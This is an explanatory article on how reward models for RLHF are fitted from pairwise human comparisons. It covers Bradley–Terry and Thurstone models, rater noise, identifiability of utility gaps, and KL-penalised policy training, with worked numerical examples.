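# Learning Nonlinear Human Preferences from Pairwise Comparisons for Reward Models

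## What does a choice between two options record, and what is a reward model?

Reward modelling is a method for training an AI system on human judgements when nobody can write down a formula for a good result. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a function, usually a neural network, to those choices. This function is the reward model, and it gives any output a number, called its score. Engineers then train the AI system to produce outputs with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely heavily on it (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

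Utility is how much an output is worth to the person who judges it. The score is an estimate of utility fitted to limited evidence, because each judgement records only that one person, on one occasion, chose one output over another.

### From the rater's screen to the trained system

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether chat assistants should use what they remember about a user. Participants saw one of their own past questions with Response A and Response B side by side. They rated which answer they would prefer to receive on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note with their reasons. The instructions asked for an overall preference and did not tell participants to give any quality more weight.

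Most of this detail never reaches the reward model, because engineers commonly reduce each judgement to a pair of labels, one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick note that this discards the size of the difference and ignores how hard the question was and how good the two responses were on average. A narrow win between two poor answers is recorded the same way as a clear win between two good ones.

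The usual way to fit a reward model, described in Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, is to start from an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number instead of text. The network scores both responses, and a link function converts the difference in scores into the probability that a person would choose one over the other. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice. With the common logistic link function, if the chosen response scores 1 point above the other, its predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point below, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so the network's weights change more. After training on many thousands of pairs, the network can score responses that no person has compared, which is the reason for building it.

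The last stage changes the policy, meaning the AI system under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake the policy would drift towards odd outputs that happen to exploit errors in the reward model. Engineers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), a cost that keeps the new policy close to the one it started from. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

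average score under the new policy − γ × KL divergence of the new policy from the old

where the KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own outputs, of ln(new probability ÷ old probability), and γ sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states and proves. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another can bring no net gain. That condition holds only if score − γ × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) comes to the same value for every response, and solving it for the new probability gives

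new probability = old probability × exp(score ÷ γ) ÷ Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, tilted by an exponential factor in its score. When γ is very large the tilt vanishes and the policy stays put; as γ shrinks towards zero, the policy piles up on the highest-scoring response that the old policy could produce. No one can list every possible response, so practical algorithms approach this optimum by sampling and do not hit it exactly.

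### Why the size of a score difference matters

Ordinal information is a ranking of the options. Cardinal information also includes how differences in utility compare, for example that the step from A to B adds as much utility as the step from B to C. The order of the scores is enough to pick the best response from a batch, but the tilting formula also uses the size of the gaps between scores. It multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(score gap ÷ γ), so with γ = 1 a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a gap of 3 by about 20.

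Suppose the old policy produced three responses equally often, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With γ = 1, the new policy produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If the middle score is 1.9 instead, the order is the same, but the shares become 7%, 44% and 49%. The sizes of the gaps matter because training raises the average score. Whether always giving the middle response has a higher average score than giving the best or the worst with equal probability depends on how far the middle score is from each end, and the order alone doesn't determine that.

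Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels in Z. Multiplying all scores by a positive factor has the same effect as dividing γ by that factor, so adjusting γ can undo it. But changing the size of one score gap relative to another produces a different policy, even if the reward model still ranks every pair correctly.

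### Why people compare when they could rate

Although amounts matter, people are bad at supplying them. Zhao notes that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or safer. One rater's 7 also may not mean the same as another's, whereas a comparison needs no shared scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games. They found that comparisons were easier for people than numerical scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Their raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to answer.

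Comparing responses can itself distort judgments. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that AI judges can miss subtle differences when they score responses one at a time, but inflate minor ones, such as tone and style, when they see responses side by side. Comparisons can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. These effects may not carry over fully to human raters, but a side-by-side screen plainly draws attention to whatever differs.

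A comparison also doesn't record why the rater preferred one option. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The rater picks the cautious one. The label doesn't show how much weight the rater gave to caution relative to brevity, or how the same rater would choose between two longer answers. The reward model has to infer this from other pairs, or extrapolate where the data contain no relevant ones.

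### Why the same person can answer differently

In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated the same pairs in as many as ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the patients' positions on the screen. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the larger study (82 people) made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On contested pairs, participants across both studies chose differently from usual roughly 10 to 18% of the time. They did so more often on pairs that they found difficult and took longer to decide.

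Judgements of AI answers seem even less consistent, though the evidence is slight. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same side in 51 of 75 cases. They did so 74% of the time when they had first said "much better" and 59% of the time when they had said "slightly better". The other 24 cases include second verdicts of "about the same", so they are not all reversals. Even so, a reward model that matched every one of a rater's labels would match some that the rater would not repeat. This is relevant to the 60 to 75% agreement between people and reward models that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick report from the early language-model work.

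One explanation for this pattern comes from the psychologist Thurstone, who proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that the value a person perceives in a thing fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common level. The closer two things are in value, the more often these fluctuations reverse their order. Raters also make simple mistakes, even when one clip is far better than the other, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

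A more radical possibility is that people partly make up their preferences when asked. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses and then justify their choices, but on some trials showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and some went on to praise the rejected text. This is limited evidence about the labels themselves, because the choice came before the swap, and someone skimming unfamiliar text for pay may have had a good reason and forgotten it. But it is evidence against treating the reasons people write down as a reliable record of why they chose.

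Inconsistent choices make labels noisier, but they also carry information about how large the gap between two options is. If people always repeated their choices, every pair would come out 100 to 0 and the data would record only an ordering. Because people waver, each pair has a choice probability, the chance that a person picks one option over the other when asked again, and we can read a 55% preference as a narrow gap and a 95% preference as a wide one. This reading depends on an assumption about the noise. In a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone drew three specimens where B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, although one gap is 1.5 times as large as the other. The percentages match because the specimens on either side of the larger gap also fluctuate more.

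In his third experiment, Wu flipped a growing share of the training labels at random and refitted the reward model each time. Flipping about a sixth of the labels for a small network, or a third for a larger one, halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses. But accuracy at ordering pairs fell by less than one percentage point when a tenth of the labels were flipped. In the tilting formula, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling γ, so careless labelling can weaken training even when the usual accuracy check looks fine.

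Thurstone offered his law as the missing theory behind the scales on which another psychologist, Thorndike, had already placed handwriting specimens and children's drawings. He also reported its use on opinions about disputed public issues. The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. In 1952 Bradley and Terry proposed a model that works with the logarithm of the odds of a choice, the logit. Agresti (1992) illustrates the kind of data it suits with wine-tasters who try chardonnays two at a time. Christiano and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry form, but instead of scoring a fixed list of items, they used a neural network that could score clips nobody had compared. They trained a policy on those scores while people went on supplying judgements.

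### Three meanings of "nonlinear preference"

The phrase can mean several things, and the length of an answer is enough to show how they differ. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to descale a kettle.

Lengthening the answer from 20 words to 80 probably helps a good deal, because it can now name the descaler and the waiting time. Going from 80 to 200 helps a little. Beyond that, more words add nothing and eventually annoy the reader. Utility plotted against length is therefore a curve rather than a straight line. A preference is called saturating when further gains in a quality add less and less utility.

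The value of length may also depend on another quality, such as accuracy. This person would welcome a hundred extra words of correct instructions but would rather not have them if they were wrong. Even if utility changed linearly with length at each level of accuracy, no fixed number of points per word would describe this person's preferences. The value of each word changes with accuracy, so the nonlinearity comes from how the two qualities combine.

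In the remaining sense the person's taste may be perfectly simple and the curve sits in the measurement. Say three answers have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and the reward model gives them 1, 4 and 9, perhaps because raters wavered more over one pair than over the other. The order is right. The scores nonetheless suggest that the last step is worth far more than the one before it, and a policy trained under the tilting formula will lean towards the third answer accordingly. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell this case from that of a person who really does prize the third answer. (Designers sometimes bend a score on purpose, which is nonlinearity of the same kind.)

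All three differ from the flattening that occurs because a choice probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose a person's utility rises by one logit with every additional 100 words, without limit. Against a 100-word answer, a 200-word answer wins 73% of the time, a 300-word answer 88%, a 400-word answer 95% and a 500-word answer 98%. These percentages level off because of the link function, not because the person is satiated, and converting them back into logits gives a straight line.

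If the person really did stop caring about extra length at 300 words, the 300-word and 500-word answers would each beat the 100-word answer 88% of the time and would split evenly against each other. Random slips can also make win rates against a short answer level off, even if the preference for length keeps growing, because a rater who answers at random one time in ten never picks even the best option more than 95% of the time. Comparing the two long answers directly distinguishes these explanations. A person who stopped caring at 300 words picks the longer one 50% of the time, while a person who always wants more words picks it about 84% of the time, even with random slips.

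## How are noisy choices turned into scores?

The step from win rates to logits in the kettle example relied on the logistic link function, and nothing so far justifies that curve over any other. The usual justification builds on Thurstone's idea that perceptions fluctuate:

perceived value = score + noise

The person picks whichever of two options has the higher perceived value at that moment. Option A therefore beats option B when the noise on B exceeds the noise on A by less than A's lead in score. This makes the link function the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms, so the choice of noise distribution determines the link function.

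### Two kinds of noise

Thurstone assumed normal noise, the familiar bell curve. The simplest version of his law, which he labelled Case V, assumes that the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every option and that the noise on one option is independent of the noise on another. The difference between two such terms is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2, which gives

P(A beats B) = Φ((score of A − score of B) ÷ σ√2)

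where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Nobody can work out σ from choices alone, so analysts measure scores in units of σ√2 and drop the denominator. A lead of 1 unit then means an 84% chance of winning.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from Gumbel noise. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell with a long right-hand tail, and statisticians mostly use it for extremes, such as a river's highest level in a year. Write a and b for the two scores. The density of A's perceived value at a point x is exp(a − x) × exp(−exp(a − x)), and the chance that B's perceived value falls below x is exp(−exp(b − x)). Multiplying them and integrating over every x gives the chance that A wins:

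P(A beats B) = ∫ exp(a − x) × exp(−(exp(a) + exp(b)) × exp(−x)) dx

Substituting t = exp(−x) turns this into a standard integral, and the result is

P(A beats B) = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

which is the logistic curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give both routes, and explain the preference for the logistic curve by better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. There is also a way to the same formula without any noise terms. Under the Luce choice rule, from psychology, each option has a positive strength, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total strength on offer. The Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of that strength.

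The noise can also come from differences between raters. Sun and colleagues assume that each rater has a private bias but always gives the same answer, so chance enters only when a rater is picked at random. The resulting formula is the same. A 73% win rate may therefore come from people who each waver, or from a population in which 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. Only asking the same people again would distinguish the two. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the reward itself as random, with Bradley–Terry as a special case under particular distributional assumptions.

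### Three options and 300 choices

Suppose people compare three options, 100 times per pair. A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times, and A beats C 88 times. Maximum likelihood fitting looks for the scores that make these results most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per choice, and its logarithm is a sum:

log-likelihood = sum over i and j of (times i beat j) × ln P(i beats j)

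Only differences between scores matter, so we can fix C at 0. The results are symmetrical around B, so A leads B by the same gap d as B leads C, and A leads C by 2d. Writing F for the link function, the log-likelihood is

146 × ln F(d) + 54 × ln(1 − F(d)) + 88 × ln F(2d) + 12 × ln(1 − F(2d))

With the logistic curve, this expression peaks where each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 161 of its 200 comparisons, so d must satisfy 100 × F(d) + 100 × F(2d) = 161. That gives d = 0.995 and scores of 1.99, 1.00 and 0. With the normal curve, the peak is at d = 0.598 and the scores are 1.20, 0.60 and 0, which look smaller only because the unit is different.

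| Pair | Wins out of 100 | Bradley–Terry prediction | Thurstone prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| B over C | 73 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| A over C | 88 | 88.0 | 88.4 |

The results are about 2% more probable under the Bradley–Terry fit than under the Thurstone fit, which is too small a difference to favor either model. A win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of three or four percentage points, far more than the half-point differences in the table. Both models could still have failed to fit the data, because each has only two score gaps to match three win rates. If C had usually beaten A, no scores would have matched (a later section covers such cycles).

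The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models diverge when one response wins almost every time. Under Bradley–Terry, a 99.9% win rate corresponds to a gap of 6.91 logits, about 6.9 times the gap for a 73% win rate. Under Thurstone, it corresponds to a gap of 3.09 normal units, about 5.0 times the gap for 73%, because the normal curve approaches certainty faster. If engineers rescale both sets of scores so that the 73% gap equals 1 point and set γ = 1 in the tilting formula, training multiplies the favourite's odds in a 99.9% pair by about 1,000 with Bradley–Terry scores and by about 150 with Thurstone scores.

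More data could in principle show which curve is right. If six options are ranked so that each beats the next 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that the first will lose to the last about 7 times in 1,000 comparisons, and Thurstone predicts about 1. But a rater who answers at random one time in ten adds about 50 such losses. Careless answers therefore swamp the evidence in the lopsided comparisons where the models disagree. The next section discusses what the fitted distances mean if the curve is itself an assumption.

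### Rankings

A rater may rank several responses instead of comparing just two. The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Each pick follows the Luce rule, so the probability of picking a response is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the responses still available.

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A is picked first 67% of the time and B is then picked over C 73% of the time, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%. Fitting works as before, except that the log-likelihood of a ranking adds up one logarithm per pick. A ranking of two options is an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's score produces exactly these ranking probabilities. Normal noise gives no comparably simple formula for three or more options,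 so analysts have to integrate numerically.

The independence assumption works poorly when options are nearly alike. Offered only B and C, people pick B 73% of the time. If an exact copy of C is added, the formula predicts that B's share will fall to 58%, but someone who can't tell the copies apart would presumably still pick B 73% of the time. Raters often rank several answers that one AI system wrote to the same prompt, and those answers can be nearly identical.

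### What breaks a fit

Suppose A beat B in all 100 of their comparisons. Raising A's score always makes these results slightly more probable, so the likelihood has no peak and the best-fitting score is infinite. To keep the score finite, analysts usually penalise large scores or add imaginary results. Adding half an imaginary win to each side gives a gap of 5.3 logits, while adding a whole win to each gives 4.6. The data show only that the gap is large, and its estimated size depends on the correction the analyst chooses.

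A different failure occurs when no comparisons connect two groups of options. If people compare A with B and D with E, but never compare across the pairs, we can add 10 to the scores of both D and E without changing the predicted choices within either pair. A finite, unique set of scores (apart from a constant added to all of them) exists only if, however we divide the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Sun and colleagues credit Ford (1957) with the original proof that scores can be recovered.

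*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* argues that the problem also affects direct preference optimisation, which tunes a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Several solutions can minimise its loss, but only one has the required linear relationship to the true reward.

Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, fix this constant by making each prompt's scores add up to zero. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to an average of zero and rescaled them to a constant standard deviation before training on them.

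Careless answers distort a fit without stopping it. To allow for the 10% of random answers that they assumed, Christiano and colleagues replaced the plain Bradley–Terry probability with

P(A beats B) = 0.9 × F(gap) + 0.05

where F is the logistic curve and the 0.05 is A's even share of the random answers.

Leaving slips out of the model shrinks the estimates of large gaps much more than those of small ones. If raters slip 10% of the time, a true gap of 6.9 logits produces a win rate of 94.9%, and a model without slips estimates the gap as 2.9. A true gap of 0.99 is estimated as 0.88.

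The correction can also do harm if the assumed rate is too high. Applied to the three options above, it turns the 73% steps into gaps of 1.13 each and the 88% result into a gap of 2.47, which is more than the two steps combined. A win rate above 95% would have no finite score.

Raters also differ from one another. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater a reliability β between −1 and 1 and multiply the score gap by it:

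P(rater picks A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

A rater with β = 1 chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, a rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and a rater with β = −1 tends to pick the worse option. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how well each rater's choices track the current scores and re-estimating the scores with less weight on unreliable raters.

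The extra freedom means that different sets of scores can predict the same choices. Doubling every score and halving every β changes no prediction, so Shejole and colleagues fix the overall size of the scores. Reversing the sign of every score and every β also changes no prediction, so we can't tell the right ranking from its reverse without assuming that most raters are honest.

On real data, the reliability method improved only slightly on plain Bradley–Terry scores. In one dataset, 4,091 crowdworkers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older, which the researchers could check against the people's real ages. Plain Bradley–Terry put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and the reliability method 79.21%. The gain may have been small because the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. On a smaller set of judgements about how hard passages are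 to read, plain Bradley–Terry scored 68.04% and the reliability method 69.59%, while an older reliability method, Crowd-BT, did best with 70.02%.

When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44.4% of all workers, plain Bradley–Terry rankings got much worse, while methods that estimate reliability held up better. Questions about age have a right answer, but a rater of chat responses who keeps disagreeing with the majority may simply want something else from an assistant, and these methods would count that as unreliability.

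### From a score for each item to a network

The models so far give every item its own score and need many comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues contrast Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, with a typical reward-modelling dataset. Chatbot Arena ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In the reward-modelling dataset, N responses appear in only N/2 comparisons, one each. Recovering N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N × ln N comparisons. With one comparison each, every winner is undefeated and no response is compared with any outside its pair, so separate scores would be useless. They also could not be used to score a new response.

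The remedy is to compute the score from features of the response. Suppose a fit to comparisons of answers about the kettle gives 1.5 points for naming the descaler and takes off 0.2 points per hundred words. An answer that names it in 300 words scores 0.9 and a vague one of 100 words scores −0.2. The gap of 1.1 implies that people would pick the first 75% of the time. This works even if nobody has compared either answer, because the fit estimates two weights and every comparison in the dataset helps estimate both. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to Springall, who made the score a weighted sum of features in 1973. The fit is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Later statisticians allowed curved functions of the features.

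In today's reward models, the features are an embedding, a long list of numbers that the language model uses to represent a text. The output layer turns this list into a score. The same network scores both responses, so swapping them exactly reverses the predicted preference. The training loss for each comparison is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the response that won. Summed over all comparisons, this loss is the negative of the log-likelihood from the three-option example, with the network's outputs in place of the separate scores.

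Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the observed winner. The gradient is therefore 0.27 if the model gave the winner a 73% chance, and 0.73 if it gave the winner a 27% chance. If the same pair is compared many times, the gradients cancel when the predicted probability equals the observed win rate.

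A large network can still memorise the labels and keep widening the gaps between scores, much as an undefeated option's score keeps rising. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons from each network and adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on those comparisons at 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. They also trained several networks on different samples of the comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them.

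In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) assume that a rater has an implicit preference distribution over outputs and chooses by the Luce rule, with the probabilities as strengths. If every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, the loss is lowest when exp(score) is proportional to that distribution. For the three options above, the distribution would put 67% on A, 24% on B and 9% on C.

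"Learning Nonlinear Human Preferences from Pairwise Comparisons for Reward Models" tested this on a made-up distribution with two humps between −10 and 10. After training on 32,768 simulated choices, a small network's scores reproduced both humps. The paper also warns that a wrong assumption about how raters choose can produce a badly tuned policy, and that this is likely when raters have diverse viewpoints.

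### A tournament model for responses that appear only once

The Bradley–Terry model suits players who meet repeatedly, and Sun and colleagues ask whether it is justified when each response appears in only one comparison. They prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, a network trained with the cross-entropy loss converges to the true preference probabilities, and the differences between its scores converge to the true differences. This determines the scores except for a constant added to all of them.

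The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry rule, that utility is a smooth function of the embedding, that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and that few of the choice probabilities lie near 0 or 1.

The guarantee is also weak at practical sizes. The main term of the error bound shrinks as n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, β measures the smoothness of the utility function, α measures how rarely extreme probabilities occur, and d is the length of the embedding. With α = 1, β = 2 and d = 100, a thousandfold increase in comparisons shrinks the term by less than a quarter, and real embeddings are often much longer. The bound is a worst case, so actual learning may be much faster. The theorem shows that the method has the right target, but it doesn't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice.

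In the proof, an error in the estimated probability p produces an error in the score gap about 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) times as large. Mistaking 50% for 51% changes the gap by 0.04 logits, and mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that raters should compare responses that are close in value.

Luo and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite. Their theory covers the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, and it bounds the regret, which is the utility lost when the response that the fitted model scores highest isn't the best one. The bound is much tighter if people clearly prefer the best response to each alternative. When the squared error of the scores falls by a factor of 1,000, the regret bound falls by a factor of 10 without that condition, and by nearly 1,000 when the preferences are as clear as possible. The two results are compatible because clear preferences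 make it easy to pick the best response, while close comparisons are better for measuring how far apart two responses are.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to preserve the true order of responses, because any order-preserving transformation of the utility leads to the same best response. They therefore consider the paired structure of the Bradley–Terry loss optional and propose an ordinary classifier, trained to predict from each response alone whether it "won" or "lost". The logit of its predicted chance of winning serves as the score.

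In the three-option example, A won 80.5% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 19.5%, so the classifier's scores would be 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but the gaps between adjacent scores are 1.42, compared with 1.00 under Bradley–Terry. The classifier also doesn't account for which responses each one was compared with, so a mediocre response compared only with bad ones gets a high score.

To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experimental setups. They varied which of six language models wrote the responses, the dataset (prompts about helpfulness or harmlessness), how responses were selected, the amount and quality of the labels, the type of reward model and the random seed. An existing reward model supplied the "true" utilities, and a simulated rater, rather than a person, picked the better response with a probability given by a logistic function of the utility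 gap. Each fitted model then chose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the researchers recorded the true utility of its choice.

The classifiers did better overall. With 40,000 comparisons and label error rates from 5% to 38%, their performance fell less as errors increased, and Bradley–Terry did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. At one fixed noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, so a wrong link function can't explain why Bradley–Terry did worse. The cause must be something about learning from noisy labels, but the experiments don't isolate it.

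Choosing the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training under a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. The experiments therefore support using classifiers to pick from a batch, but they don't settle whether classifiers work well in reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which connects the otherwise separate sets of comparisons for each prompt. Two answers from one system to the same prompt tend to be of similar quality, so raters often mislabel which is better. Comparing across prompts widens the gaps in quality, which makes the labels more accurate. In a simple case where utilities are normally distributed, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% when the variance of the utilities becomes ten times as large. In the simulations, comparisons across prompts produced better reward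 models. The gain was greatest when the two answers to a prompt were nearly equal in quality, and there was no evident harm when they were far apart.

A simulated rater has a number for every response, so it can compare any two. A person would have to judge, for example, whether an answer about descaling a kettle is better than one about a tax return, and the experiments don't show how consistently people could do that.

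## Do choice frequencies show how much better an option is?

A scaling model turns win rates into distances between options. More comparisons make those distances more precise, but they don't show that the distances are differences in utility. In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. Comparisons normally identify the order of the utilities, because the better option wins more than half the time. They identify the spacing between utilities only if we also assume something about the noise in the choices.

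### Why a perfect rater gives less information

If a rater's choices are perfectly consistent and free of mistakes, they show only the order of the rater's preferences. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 predict the same choices as utilities of 100, 2 and 1, so more comparisons would not show how much better one option is than another.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for systems that act over many steps, like the game players that Christiano and colleagues trained. Each step earns a reward, and a clip is worth the sum of its steps' rewards, with later steps counting for less. If raters' choices follow Boltzmann noise, which is another name for the Bradley–Terry rule, and the noise level is known, then unlimited comparisons of clips determine the reward of every step that can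 occur. They also fix the zero of the scale, because the theorem lets raters compare a clip with an empty one. If raters make no errors, the comparisons do not determine at least the unit of the scale, and in some environments any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero would fit the data equally well.

A noisy rater can therefore reveal more than a flawless one, because a Boltzmann rater's error rate shows the size of the utility gap. Skalse and colleagues add that many other kinds of noise lack this property. A rater who picks the worse option 10% of the time, however large the gap, produces a 90% win rate for every pair, so the data again give only the order of the options. Normal noise of a fixed and known size would work as well as Boltzmann noise, because its link function also rises strictly with the gap, so we can invert it. The method needs an error rate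 that depends only on the utility gap, in a way we know.

Missing information about how much better one option is than another doesn't always matter. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity left by most kinds of data doesn't affect the best policy for a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance, because choosing between gambles requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. Their theorems also assume unlimited data from raters who behave exactly as the model describes, and they consider it unlikely that real raters do.

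### Which column is utility?

Three options, C, B and A, have the following numbers attached to them.

| Option | Worth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2.3 |
| A | 100 | 4.6 |

If worth is the strength in the Luce rule, B beats C with probability 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, A beats B 91% of the time, and A beats C 99% of the time. Applying the logistic function to the differences between scores gives the same percentages, because each score is the natural logarithm of the worth beside it. The two columns therefore describe the same model, and no amount of choice data could favour one over the other.

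B is 9% of the way from C to A in the worth column and halfway in the score column. If worth is utility, a coin flip between A and C averages 50.5 and is far better than B, but if the score is utility, the coin flip and B are equally good.

The choice of column also changes training. With γ = 1, applying the tilting formula to the scores multiplies the odds of B against C and of A against B by 10 each. Applying it to the worths multiplies the odds of B against C by about 8,000 and the odds of A against B by a 40-digit number. Adjusting γ can't reconcile the two, because the gaps between neighboring options are equal in the scores, while in the worths the gap between A and B is ten times the gap between B and C.

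Reward modellers use the score column because they write the choice rule as a function of a difference. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a utility function relatively cardinal if its spacing is fixed only within a given format, such as differences or ratios. In their example, if differences between utilities represent a person's comparisons, then ratios of the exponentiated utilities represent the same comparisons. If we require differences, only the zero and the unit remain free, but nothing in the person's choices makes us require differences.

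### A curve in utility or a curve in the noise

The columns differ only in how we write the rule. Two people who really value things differently can also make nearly the same choices. Suppose Ana and Ben compare answers that contain different numbers of useful tips. Ana's utility is the logarithm of the number of tips, so each doubling adds the same amount. The utility she perceives in any answer fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ben's utility is the number of tips, so a tenth tip is worth as much to him as the first. The utility he perceives in an answer with x tips fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5x, because long lists are harder to judge.

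Assume normal noise for both. If the longer list has r times as many tips as the shorter one, the chances that they pick it are

Ana: Φ(ln r ÷ (0.5 × √2))

Ben: Φ((r − 1) ÷ (0.5 × √(1 + r²)))

| Ratio of tips | Ana picks the longer list | Ben picks the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 71% |
| 2 | 84% | 81% |
| 3 | 94% | 90% |

At that ratio, it takes about 1,200 comparisons to separate 84% from 81% by two standard errors. At a ratio of 3, fewer than about 200 are enough, but only if nobody answers carelessly. If Ana answers at random one time in ten, her 94% falls to 90%.

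Their interests differ much more than their choices. Ana would be as happy with 10 tips as with a coin flip between 5 and 20, while Ben would prefer the coin flip, which averages 12.5 tips. A reward model fitted with constant noise would give both roughly Ana's curve.

Ben's choices match Ana's exactly if his noise is changed so that he misjudges each list by a random percentage. He then perceives x × exp(noise), where the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and picks whichever list seems longer. The logarithm of his perceived value is ln x + noise, which is Ana's perceived value, and taking logarithms doesn't change which of two numbers is larger. For every pair, Ben therefore chooses each list with the same probability as Ana, so the two can't be distinguished even with unlimited comparisons.

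The same approach works for any model in which perceived values fluctuate. Applying an increasing function to every perceived value doesn't change which option has the highest value, so curvature in the utilities can always be replaced by a change in the noise distribution. If a fitted score flattens as answers get longer, readers may gain less from each added paragraph, or they may find long answers harder to compare.

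### Leaving the shape of the link function open

Fitting utilities to choices doesn't require assuming that the noise follows a logistic curve, or any particular curve, as long as win rates depend only on differences in utility. Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gives conditions under which some utility function makes this true, so that one pair has a higher win rate than another exactly when its utility gap is larger. Ryan's *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (2015) states the two conditions in modern form.

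The quadruple condition requires that, for any four options, A beats B at least as often as C beats D if and only if A beats C at least as often as B beats D. This mirrors the arithmetic of utilities, where u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) rearranges to u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D). The solvability condition requires that if A beats B more than 60% of the time and beats C less than 60% of the time, there is some option that A beats exactly 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other percentage.

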